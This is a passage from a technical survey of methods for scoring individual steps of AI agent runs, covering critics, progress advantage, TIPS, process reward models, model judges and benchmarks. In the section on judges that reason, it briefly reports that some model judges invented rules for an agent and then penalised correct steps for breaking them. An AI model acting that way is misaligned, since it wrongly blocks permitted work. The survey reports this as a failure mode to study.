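| 2. Sends the wrong message | −0.50 | −0.21 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
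| 3. Corrects itself | +0.40 | +0.58 | +0.73 | +0.75 |
| 4. Issues the refund | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |

With λ at 1, the wrong message scores +0.25 because the run happened to succeed. The score is right on average across runs that contain the message. It is +0.25 in the quarter that succeed and −0.75 in the rest, so the mean is −0.50. In any single run, however, the score mostly reflects what happened after the message.

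A lower λ removes that noise but relies more on the critic. With λ at 1, the score uses only the critic's estimate for the state before the step. An error in that estimate shifts the scores of all possible steps from that state equally, so it doesn't change which one is best. With λ at 0, the score also uses the critic's estimate for the state after the step. The error in that estimate differs from step to step, so it can reverse their order.

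Training can tolerate the noise that comes with a high λ because it averages over many runs. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.95 to 1 and found that 1 worked best. An evaluator judging one step of one run can't average the noise away and needs a low λ. The score then depends on how accurately the critic estimates the change in value from one state to the next.

### How accurate critics are at single steps

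Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this on critics trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. They ran 256 continuations from each intermediate state in a set of mathematical solutions and treated the average outcome as the state's true value. The critics looked good by the usual measure, explained variance, scoring between 0.7 and 0.9. Explained variance compares a critic's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the average value, so a perfect critic scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0.

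They then sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest true value. The critic for their 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems stayed near chance (one in five) for most of training and improved only slightly. A critic can have high explained variance and still fail this test if it mainly separates easy problems from hard ones. Near-ties may also have made the test harder, because most steps in these solutions barely changed the chance of success. But estimates from a few continuations identified the best step far more often, so ties can't be the main reason for the critic's poor results.

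The critic's errors also grew as a solution went on, while estimates from continuations became more accurate because less could still go wrong. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied. Another of their results fits this explanation: when they made the policy's choices more random, training with continuations improved faster, but training with a critic stopped benefiting and broke down at the highest setting.

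Wang and colleagues asked the easier question of whether the critic can tell if the chance of success has risen or fallen. They took solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model and marked nine points in each, from 10% to 90% of its length. They ran up to 128 continuations from each point, about 5.9 million in total across two kinds of critic and five stages of training, and checked whether the critic and the continuations agreed on the direction of change between neighbouring points. The PPO critic agreed with the continuations 50.3% of the time at the first stage and 45.9% at the last. In one case, the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, and its measured chance of success fell by 0.99, while the critic predicted a rise of 0.04.

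The poor result might be due to the policy changing while the critic trains. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues trained critics on runs from a fixed policy. A standard critic was still right only 50.5% or 50.7% of the time, depending on the loss function. Their redesigned critic was right 52.7% of the time.

### Noise in the reference

The reference continuations give only an estimate of the chance of success, and the error in that estimate limits the accuracy that any critic can show. Suppose the chance of success rises from 0.50 to 0.52 between two points. With 128 continuations at each point, the standard error of the measured change is about 0.06, so the measured change has the right sign only about 63% of the time, and even a perfect critic would score about 63% on changes like this.

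If the measured direction is right with probability q, the critic's is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the two agree with probability

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If q were 0.8, for example, the measured figures of 50.7% and 52.7% would correspond to true accuracies of about 51% and 55%. Noise therefore makes the redesigned critic's advantage look smaller than it is, but both critics would still be weak after correcting for it. When Wang and colleagues counted only changes larger than one standard error, the accuracies were 51.1% and 53.9%. Some changes of that size are still pure noise.

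Independent noise moves the agreement towards 50% but not past it, so it can't make a useful critic score 45.9%. Sampling error is also an unlikely cause, because about 2,000 intervals at that stage had a measurable change. A systematic drift would produce such a figure. If a critic's predictions usually fell towards the end of a solution while the true chance of success usually rose, the critic would be wrong more often than right.

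### Adding up changes in log-odds

The redesigned critic uses a property of probabilities. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 and 0.25 to odds of 1/3. Bayes' rule gives the change in log-odds when the agent takes step a from state s:

log-odds V(s′) − log-odds V(s) = log [P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure)]

The fraction on the right is how often the agent takes this step in runs that go on to succeed, divided by how often it does so in runs that go on to fail. In the refund run, the wrong message multiplies the odds of success by 1/9, from 3 to 1/3. So from the state before the message, the agent sends it nine times as often in runs that fail as in runs that succeed.

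The log-odds at any point equal the starting log-odds plus all the changes so far. A standard critic outputs a separate value at each position in the text, while the critic in *TPPO* outputs a change in log-odds, adds it to the running total and converts the total into a probability. Its only training labels are still the final outcomes. Each change affects every later prediction in the run, so the errors in all those predictions contribute to its training signal.

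The equation holds for the true values under a fixed policy and assumes that every run either succeeds or fails. Wang and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the network learns the true changes. An evaluator should also convert the log-odds totals back into probabilities before subtracting, because a change in log-odds doesn't measure how much harm a step did. For example, a fall in the chance of success from 0.99 to 0.90 is larger in log-odds than a fall from 0.75 to 0.25.

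The new critic improved training more than its directional accuracy might suggest. Models of two sizes trained with it scored on average 7.0 and 8.4 percentage points higher than models trained with a standard critic. Wang and colleagues used λ = 1 in these runs, so each step's score depended on the outcome and the overall level of the predictions as well as on local changes. At the last four of the five stages, the signs of these step scores agreed with the reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than those from a standard critic.

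### Reading step scores from a trained policy

A policy changes during reinforcement learning, and the changes themselves contain information about which steps are good. Many training methods penalise the policy for moving away from its reference policy, the version from which training started. For each step, the penalty is

β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

where β sets its strength. The average of this log-ratio over the policy's choices is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, so researchers call the method KL-regularised training.

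Consider a single state, and let Q(s, a) include later penalties as well as later rewards. The best policy for that state maximises

Σ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))]

where the sum runs over the possible steps. With the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, the solution is

π\*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

Here V(s) is the largest total that the policy can achieve, and it is also the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

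β log(π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the advantage. If training has reached its optimum, an evaluator can therefore calculate the advantage of any step from the probabilities that the two models assign to that step, without a critic or continuations.

Suppose that in the state before the order query in the refund run, the query has an action value of 0.70 and answering from memory has a value of 0.50. The reference policy chooses each half the time, and β is 0.2. The best policy then chooses the query 73% of the time. The scaled log-ratios are 0.2 × log(0.73/0.50) = +0.08 for the query and 0.2 × log(0.27/0.50) = −0.12 for answering from memory. They differ by 0.20, as do the action values.

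Unlike ordinary advantages, these average slightly above zero over the policy's own choices, because V(s) already subtracts the penalty. They also describe an optimal policy rather than the current agent.

### From implicit rewards to progress advantage

Earlier work treated the same log-ratio as a reward. ImplicitPRM (2025) learned step scores this way from solutions labelled only as right or wrong, and PRIME (2025) used implicit rewards of this kind to train reasoning models. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this interpretation fails for tool-using agents when the environment is random.

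The failure follows from the definition of Q. The action value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, so

β log(π\* / π_ref) = r + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

When a model only writes text, the next state is certain, so E[V(s′)] equals V(s′). Summing the scaled log-ratios over a run cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the starting state. All runs from the same prompt share that starting value, so ranking them by this sum also ranks them by total reward.

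With a random environment, the value of the next state differs from its expected value, and the cancellation leaves a remainder:

sum of scaled log-ratios = total reward − V(start) − luck

Luck here is the sum of V(s′) − E[V(s′)] over the run. Pan and Schölkopf make the same split between luck and the agent's contribution, which the log-ratios supply. Suppose two runs send the same order query, and the database answers in one and times out in the other. The query has the same log-ratio in both runs, because the agent chose it before the database responded. An advantage should also be unaffected by the response, so the log-ratio suits that role even though it is a poor measure of the rewards the two runs received. Oh and colleagues call the log-ratio, interpreted as an advantage, the progress advantage.

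Two runs with equally good decisions get the same total score even if one fails through bad luck, so a perfect progress advantage would still not fully predict outcomes in a random environment.

### Results on agents

Oh and colleagues first used progress advantage to choose among finished runs. Two models attempted each task eight times in four environments that covered tool calling, online shopping, general office tasks and airline customer service. The table gives the average success rate of the chosen runs.

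| How the run was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the eight | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| One run without random sampling | 33.4% | 54.6% |
| By the best of three trained reward models | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| By progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| By a perfect judge | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The gains came almost entirely from shopping and airline service tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on shopping tasks, progress advantage raised the success rate from an average of 26.4% to 42%. On tool calling, it matched a single run without random sampling. On office tasks, it did worse than that run, although even a perfect judge could only have matched it.

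In a second test, Oh and colleagues used progress advantage to predict whether a customer-service run would succeed. They measured its performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models, progress advantage reached 0.72 to 0.87 on airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on retail tasks. It did better than all the trained reward models on airline tasks and nearly all of them on retail tasks. On retail tasks, a large language model acting as a judge, Sonnet 4.6, did far better than progress advantage for three of the four models, reaching 0.85 to 0.90. On airline tasks, progress advantage beat the judge for three models, but there were only 50 runs per model, so an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of at least 0.06.

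The score also worked on other models' runs. With Gemma4-4B and its reference policy as the scorer, AUROC was 0.75 for runs by Qwen3.5-9B and 0.73 for runs by a 14-billion-parameter model. These scores measure how good a step would be for Gemma4-4B rather than for the agent that took it.

The third test was to find the decisive error in failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. Oh and colleagues picked the step with the lowest progress advantage and compared it with the labelled error. On one of the benchmark's two parts, this method did nearly as well as a model trained specifically for the task, though the task was hard for all the methods.

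### Testing the assumptions behind progress advantage

The derivation assumes that the policy has reached the optimum of its training objective. Oh and colleagues call this assumption "barely falsifiable" for public models, because developers rarely publish their full training settings. If training rarely reached a certain kind of state, the two policies may still give nearly the same probabilities there. Every step in that state then scores close to zero, however good or bad it is. The scores also depend on the rewards that the developer used, so a bad habit gets a high score if training rewarded it.

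Many training algorithms use clipping instead of a KL penalty. Clipping limits how much each update can change the probability of a step. Oh and colleagues prove that if clipping keeps all these probabilities close to the reference policy's, the KL divergence is also small. But a policy can stay close to its reference without having the exponential form that makes the log-ratio equal the advantage. Also, PPO, as Kazemnejad and colleagues describe it, clips relative to the policy from the previous iteration, so over hundreds of updates the policy can move far from where it started.

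The evaluator also needs the right reference policy, which developers often don't release. Oh and colleagues mostly used the published base model, which may be several training stages away from the true reference. To measure the effect, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two puzzle games and chose among 128 runs for each of 64 starting positions. In Sokoban, which has no randomness, using the true reference led to a successful run every time. Using a more distant base model improved on random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. Averaging the weights of the base model and the trained model as a substitute reference closed about 60% of the gap.

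The other game, FrozenLake, has a slippery surface, so the intended move works only 80% of the time. All three references improved on random choice by similar amounts but stayed far below a perfect judge. Progress advantage can identify the run with the best decisions, while the perfect judge picks a run already known to have succeeded, whether through skill or luck.

Weight averaging was less reliable with public models. For Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, simple averaging mostly made the predictions worse, while a more elaborate merging method usually improved them. An evaluator therefore has to test a substitute reference on runs with known outcomes rather than choose it from theory alone.

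The last difficulty is combining the scores of individual tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. The derivation supports adding them. Oh and colleagues tried many rules and chose the best for each task. To select runs, they averaged the token scores within each step and took the lowest average. To predict success, they took the highest token score in each step and averaged these over the steps. Choosing a rule on the same small set of runs used to test it makes the result look better than it would be on new runs. They report that a single rule for all tasks still beat the other methods, which is better evidence for the score itself.

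On average, the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's predicted success better than either policy's probabilities alone. One airline run suggests why. The trained policy gave low probabilities to a correct tool call, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary sentences. The reference policy did too, so the ratio removed the effect and gave the call a positive score.

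### Learning step labels from outcome labels

Critics and log-ratios both produce numbers about future success. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces TIPS, a method for judging whether each step is correct without human step labels. TIPS trains a language model to read a finished run, reason about it in writing, label each step as right or wrong, and then predict whether the run succeeded. The model gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it labelled the steps.

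The step labels can still improve, because a model that detects a mistake in a step is more likely to predict correctly that the answer is wrong. Fan and colleagues train with GRPO, so the reasoning that found the mistake and the label that marked it both get credit for the correct prediction.

Fan and colleagues support this with a result from information theory. The written reasoning must contain at least this much information about the true step labels:

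(uncertainty about the outcome) − (uncertainty due to prediction errors) − (uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known)

The first and last terms also account for the information available to the model before it starts reasoning. Suppose success and failure are equally likely at that point, giving 1 bit of uncertainty, and the final prediction is wrong 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about them. If the step labels instead leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the result is negative and doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about them.

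The guarantee is small even in the best case, because an outcome with two possibilities contains at most 1 bit. Finding the first error in a ten-step solution, or establishing that there is none, has eleven possible answers and can take up to 3.5 bits. The bound also covers only the reasoning and doesn't ensure that the printed step labels match it. The evidence for TIPS is therefore mainly experimental.

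Fan and colleagues used ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. They trained several kinds of evaluator from the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so the evaluators can be compared directly.

| Evaluator | Source of training labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ImplicitPRM | Outcomes of 3,200 runs | 26.7 |
| ImplicitPRM | Outcomes of 197,000 runs | 41.5 |
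| AutoPSV | Outcomes of 3,200 runs | 28.6 |
| AutoPSV | Outcomes of 197,000 runs | 45.3 |
| *SCAN* | Continuations | 61.7 |
| The model without further training | None | 63.8 |
| TIPS | Outcomes of 3,200 runs | 77.7 |

ImplicitPRM and AutoPSV did far worse than asking the untrained model to check the steps, partly because they estimate the chance of success, while ProcessBench tests correctness. They also output a score without any written reasoning. TIPS began with a model that could already find many errors, so outcome labels strengthened an existing ability. A version of TIPS built on a model trained for longer reasoning rose from 60.3 to 85.2. That was above GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, which each scored about 79 when Fan and colleagues asked them to judge the same steps, but below OpenAI's o1-mini at 87.9.

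The gains were much smaller on runs by agents with tools. On a benchmark that measures how often an evaluator finds the first error in such runs, TIPS improved three models by 2.5, 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points on average, to between 45% and 49%. One model got worse on one of the four task types. A possible reason for the smaller gains, suggested by the information bound, is that in mathematics the correctness of the steps nearly determines whether the answer is right, whereas an agent can make only sensible tool calls and still fail, or make a bad one and recover.

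### Errors that later steps repair

Recovery is also a problem for labelling rules like the one in AutoPSV, which marks every step after the first large fall as wrong. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a model that allows for repairs. It treats the reasoning at each point as either good, meaning that it contains no unresolved error, or bad. For each step, a network estimates the probability b that the step breaks good reasoning and the probability c that it repairs bad reasoning. If p is the probability that the reasoning was good before the step, the probability afterwards is

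p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c

Suppose the reasoning so far has a score of 0.95, meaning that it is good with probability 0.95. If the next step has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0, the score falls to 0.19. If the step after that has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.7, the score rises to 0.75.

An outcome label applies directly only to the last probability in this sequence, but that probability depends on all the earlier break and repair probabilities, so training adjusts those too. The size of each adjustment depends on how much the quality of the reasoning at that point still affects the final result. If a later step would almost certainly repair any error, good and bad reasoning lead to nearly the same result, and the network learns almost nothing about the earlier step from the outcome.

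Outcome labels alone don't identify which step of a failed solution was wrong. Gan and colleagues therefore also trained on human step labels from 20% of a public dataset, with three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. The annotators stopped at the first error in each solution, so their labels could teach the network to recognize errors but gave it almost no examples of a later step correcting one. The network had to learn about corrections mainly from the outcomes.

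The method improved results by an average of 5.6% over an existing process reward model for mathematics when it guided a search for solutions, and by an average of 2.1% when it supplied rewards in training. Like the critics in *TPPO*, it attributes success and failure entirely to the steps. That suits mathematics, but an agent's run can fail because a database timed out, and a model that represents only breaks and repairs would have to attribute that failure to one of the agent's decisions.

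## Having people or models judge each step

An evaluator can have a person or model read a step and judge it directly, whereas continuations and critics score a step by estimating what tends to follow it. A judge doesn't need a copy of the environment or finished runs, and can apply standards that the chance of success doesn't capture, such as whether an inference is valid or whether the agent followed the shop's rules. But the score is only the judge's opinion, and most of the work goes into making that opinion consistent.

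The usual procedure is:

1. Cut the run into steps.
2. Define the labels and write rules for the hard cases.
3. Decide what the judge may see, including whether to show the outcome.
4. Have at least two people label each run independently.
5. Measure how often they agree, then resolve or discard the disagreements.

People are slow and expensive, so evaluators mostly use the resulting labels to check whether a language model can take over the judging.

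### Steps and labels

Each message or action is a natural step for an agent with tools, but mathematical solutions have no such unit. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions for experts to label. Some solutions had a paragraph break after every fragment, while others put several deductions in one paragraph, so the researchers had a language model redraw the breaks and removed any solution whose final answer changed in the process. The size of the steps matters because one label covers everything in a step. If a paragraph contains three sound deductions and an arithmetic slip, the label "wrong" doesn't show where the slip is.

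Steps that come after a mistake are often harder to label than the mistake itself. Suppose a solution calculates x = 2 where the right value is 3, and then does algebra with the 2. The algebra may be valid, but its results are wrong. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by having annotators mark only the earliest error, or state that there is none. But these labels don't cover anything after the first mistake, including any recovery.

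In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), people labelled every message that a tool-using agent wrote. A step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward. It gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, for example if the agent misreads a tool's output, invents evidence, breaks a policy or repeats a failed action unchanged. A reasonable step that achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error, gets 0. Such steps aren't counted as mistakes because agents often have to try things to learn how an environment works.

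After a −1, every later step that depends on the mistake also gets −1, until the agent corrects it or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. In the refund run, the wrong message about the return period gets −1 and the correction gets +1. If the agent had instead offered a voucher because the return period was supposedly over, the offer would also get −1. But if the offer left the chance of success at 0.25, its change in value would be 0, because the wrong message had already lowered that chance. A −1 therefore means that a step is wrong or depends on something wrong, whether or not the step itself does harm.

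### Agreement between annotators

Two annotators labelled each run in *AgentProcessBench* independently, and they gave the same label to 89.1% of the steps. Raw agreement can be high by accident. If two annotators each mark 9% of steps as errors at random, they agree on 0.91² + 0.09² = 84% of the steps without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

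The random annotators would have a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.767, which implies a chance agreement of about 53%. Their propagation rule probably raised agreement, because once two annotators agree on where a mistake began, they will usually also agree on the steps that depend on it. A long run therefore contains fewer independent judgements than it has steps.

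The annotators also saw official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, because pilot studies had shown that the harder tasks were confusing to label. These suggestions could have pulled both annotators towards the same answer, so a separate group relabelled 100 runs without them. This group matched the original labels on 84.06% of the steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly made the work easier, but some influence on the labels could also explain the five-point drop in agreement, so the check doesn't rule it out. The annotators didn't just copy the suggestions, because their final labels matched each model's only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time.

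For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics. Three annotators read each solution, and if they disagreed, others joined, up to five in total, until three agreed. The team discarded solutions on which no three agreed, and lost about 30% of all solutions during annotation. Even among the flawed solutions kept from the hardest problem set, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8%. Discarding the disputed solutions makes the labels more reliable, but it also limits the benchmark to cases clear enough for three experts to agree on.

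### Hiding the outcome

People rate the same decision as worse when they know it turned out badly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), students read descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, together with the results. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, so the result should have made no difference. They still rated the thinking as better when the result was good, although those who were asked said that outcomes should not count.

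This bias defeats the purpose of judging steps. A judge who knows that a run failed will look for mistakes and find them, so the step scores just repeat the outcome. In the refund run, a judge who sees the order query time out may well mark down a sound decision. Hiding the outcome from the judge is therefore safer.

An outcome can still be evidence for a judge who knows less than Baron and Hershey's students did. A judge who doesn't know how often a payment tool fails learns something from seeing it fail. But one failure is weak evidence about the failure rate, and the judge can estimate that rate much better from many other runs, without knowing how this one ended.

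Hiding the outcome usually means hiding the later steps too, because an agent's last messages tend to reveal it. This can remove evidence the judge needs. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study agents that operate software through its graphical interface. They point out that the screenshots before and after an action often show whether it worked, but its purpose may become clear only after several more actions. An agent that opens a settings menu may be about to change the right setting or the wrong one. A web search may look pointless until the agent uses the result six steps later.

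Fan and colleagues give the model judge the complete run and instruct it to judge each step only on the information available at that point. This conflicts with another of their instructions, which allows a 0 instead of a −1 for a false statement that nothing later relies on, because a judge can know that only from the later steps. An instruction to ignore the ending also may not work, since Baron and Hershey's students already believed they should ignore it and were still influenced by it.

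An evaluator with enough time can have the judge label a step twice, first after seeing only the run up to that point and again after seeing the rest. The first label is the fairer verdict on the decision, while the second also reflects what happened afterward. If the two differ, the judge can identify which later event changed the verdict, and someone else can check whether the step caused that event or it was just bad luck.

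### Mathematical solutions

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad questions. Zheng and colleagues included equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers so they could count how often a solution with a right answer contained a wrong step.

| Problem set | Level | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
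| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

On the hardest set, about half of the solutions that reached the right answer used unsound reasoning. The solutions come from models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models, but the rate of unsound reasoning among correct solutions rose with difficulty for all twelve models.

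The benchmark's F1 is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, so a judge that accepts every solution scores 0. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that existing process reward models did worse than general language models prompted to critique a solution step by step. Most of the reward models were trained on automatically generated labels, and they performed poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

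Scores have risen since then, but newer models don't always score higher. In the comparison that introduced TIPS, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, did better than two recent general models. Human step labels also remain valuable. Gan and colleagues, whose model allows for repaired errors, tested several reward models with the same training set-up. One trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1. The best overall result in their comparison came from a model with far more step-level supervision than their own.

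### Runs by agents with tools

The 1,000 runs in *AgentProcessBench* contain 8,509 labelled steps and come from five agents that each attempted the same 200 tasks. The tasks cover questions that need several lookups in Wikipedia, open-ended web research, sequences of function calls, and customer service. Fan and colleagues gave the runs to 20 language models and measured how many step labels each model matched, and in how many runs it placed the first error at the same step as the human labellers.

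| Judge | Step labels matched | First error matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 40.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

As a baseline, a judge that gave every step +1 would match about 63% of the labels, based on the published label proportions. Eight of the 20 models did worse.

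The propagation rule causes part of the gap between the two columns. Suppose people put the first error in a ten-step run at step 4, and every later step depends on it. A judge that notices the problem only at step 5 matches nine of the ten labels but misses the first error. The second column is therefore more useful to an evaluator who wants to stop an agent before it does damage. It still somewhat overstates how well judges find the first error, because it also counts runs in which neither the people nor the judge found any error.

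The models did even worse on long runs, matching the first error 11 to 22 percentage points less often on the longest quarter of the runs in each set of tasks. This matters most for customer service, where agents usually started well and made their first error late, often by violating a policy or misunderstanding a new request. In the two question-answering sets, many first errors came at the first step and were typically malformed tool calls or poor search strategies.

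Fan and colleagues examined two judges' errors in detail and found that both gave +1 too often. The judges had most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled +1. Other judges made the opposite mistake and labelled harmless exploration as an error. These steps are hard to label because repeating a search can be thorough, pointless or a sign that the agent is stuck, and often only the later steps show which. In training, labelling exploration +1 rewards agents for wasting time, while labelling it −1 discourages them from gathering information.

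Adding up step labels can also give a misleading result, even when the labels are accurate. The weakest of the five agents, a 4-billion-parameter model, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on difficult tasks, so it had less time to accumulate errors. For example, an agent that takes two good steps, makes a mistake and stops has 67% correct steps. If it instead continues for six more steps that depend on the mistake, the share falls to 22%. The propagation rule makes this effect larger, which is partly why Fan and colleagues recommend comparing judges on the first error.

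### Choosing among eight runs

Fan and colleagues also tested whether step labels help choose the best of eight runs on the web research tasks. The judge picked either the first run it predicted would succeed or the run with the largest share of +1 steps. A combined method used the step labels to choose among the runs the judge predicted would succeed. For three of the judges, the researchers also tried the combined method without error propagation, so a mistake no longer affected the labels of later steps.

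| Judge | Predicted outcome | Share of +1 steps | Combined | Combined, no propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% | – |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% | 52.8% |

The combined method beat the predicted outcome for all five judges. However, a majority vote over the eight answers, which needs no judge, was right 49.1% of the time, and only three of the five judges did better. A perfect judge would have been right 77.4% of the time.

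All these percentages are multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the test had only 53 tasks. If so, Gemini gained only one task from adding step labels. Without propagation, the reasoning version of DeepSeek scored seven tasks lower, Gemini scored three lower, and the plain version of DeepSeek scored two higher. Fan and colleagues infer that propagation helps judges that can reliably follow a chain of errors. This is plausible, because propagation would also spread a judge's false alarm about an early step to the rest of the run. But the evidence is still weak, since it comes from three judges and differences of a few tasks.

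### Judges that reason before scoring

A generative process reward model writes a critique of a step before labeling it, whereas early process reward models only output a number. A well-known example is ThinkPRM, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025). They trained a reasoning model to check solutions step by step in writing, using about 1% of the human labels in the large dataset by Lightman and colleagues. ThinkPRM outperformed models trained on the full dataset to output scores directly, probably because the reasoning model could already check mathematics fairly well and required few examples to learn the format.

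*AgentProcessBench* tested several judges of tool use both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview identified the first error in 65.8% of runs, up from 55.0%, and Qwen3-8B in 46.0%, up from 40.7%. GPT-5.2 did not improve, going from 58.3% to 57.5%. Reasoning can also lead a judge to a wrong verdict. Fan and colleagues describe models that invented rules for an agent and then marked down correct steps for breaking them.

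Training can also improve a judge. Fan and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on 800 of their runs, rewarding it for matching the human step labels. Its accuracy on the other 200 runs rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Before training, it was less accurate than simply calling every step good.

### Rubrics

A judge who labels a step simply "good" has to decide what counts as good. A rubric replaces that label with narrower yes-or-no checks. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to write 26 checks for language models that answer medical questions by searching for evidence. The checks are based on the five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear clinical question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient, and assessing the whole process.

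They then tested the checks on 300 runs. They merged two checks if their answers correlated above 0.70, rewrote any check that didn't apply more than 80% of the time, and removed any check whose answer was "yes" more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. After three rounds, 15 checks remained, and a medical expert made the final edits.

Only some checks apply to a given step. The first step must pass the checks on asking, and each search must pass those on acquiring evidence. Once the model has retrieved evidence, it must also pass the checks on appraising and applying that evidence, and the final answer must pass those on assessment. This avoids penalising a first search for not discussing evidence the model hasn't found yet.

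The removal rule suits training, because a check that every run passes can't distinguish better runs from worse ones, but it can be a mistake for safety. Suppose that in one run out of a hundred, an agent recommends a drug the patient is allergic to. A check for this error would pass 99% of the time, so the rule would delete it unless the expert put it back. Anyone who adapts this method to decide whether an agent may continue should exempt checks for rare but serious errors from the rule.

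Zhang and colleagues used the step scores as extra rewards in training. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, this raised average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks from 41.0% to 47.8% for a small model and from 56.5% to 61.2% for a larger one, so the rubric captures something useful. But a rubric score measures how well a model follows a way of working, not how likely its answer is to be right, and a strong model can skip much of that work and still be right. The larger model and DeepSeek-R1 both averaged about 51% across the five groups of checks, although DeepSeek-R1 answered 74.8% of the questions correctly.

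### Agents that operate a computer

Agents that click and type in ordinary software are harder to judge because the judge has to work largely from screenshots. For *CUARewardBench*, the Youtu-Agent Team (2025) labelled 346 steps from runs by seven such agents. They defined a good step as one that raises the chance of success and a bad step as one that lowers it. This is the same idea as a change in value, but they relied on annotators' judgement instead of continuations. They left out most redundant steps because these were hard to identify reliably. They looked for good steps that were not obvious and bad steps that seemed reasonable, including bad steps in successful runs and good ones in failed runs.

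Shang and colleagues also compared two prompts, one that shows the judge the run up to the current step and one that shows it the whole run. With the first prompt, GPT-5 recognised 92.3% of the good steps but only 61.6% of the bad ones. With the second, it recognised 64.8% of the good steps and 86.0% of the bad ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.7% and 74.9% respectively. The judge was stricter when it saw the whole run, but not more accurate. The prompts also differ in other ways, so seeing later steps may not explain all of the change.

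Shang and colleagues get better results by choosing which later steps to show the model. Their method divides a run into groups of consecutive actions with the same subgoal, such as opening a file or formatting a table. A model judges each action in the context of its group, then judges how much the group contributed to the task. Each judgement becomes a score between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the two scores. For example, an action that works and efficiently helps its group gets 0.8. If the group was only exploratory and gets 0.4, the action's final score is 0.32. The action then counts as bad because its score is below the threshold of 0.4.

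With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, this method judged 81.3% of the steps in *CUARewardBench* correctly, while the same model scored 67.3% and 70.8% with the two standard prompts. Treating the whole run as one group gave 75.7%, and cutting it into fixed windows of five screenshots gave 73.7%. With 346 steps, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the lead over GPT-5 is uncertain, but the improvement over the same model without grouping is clear.

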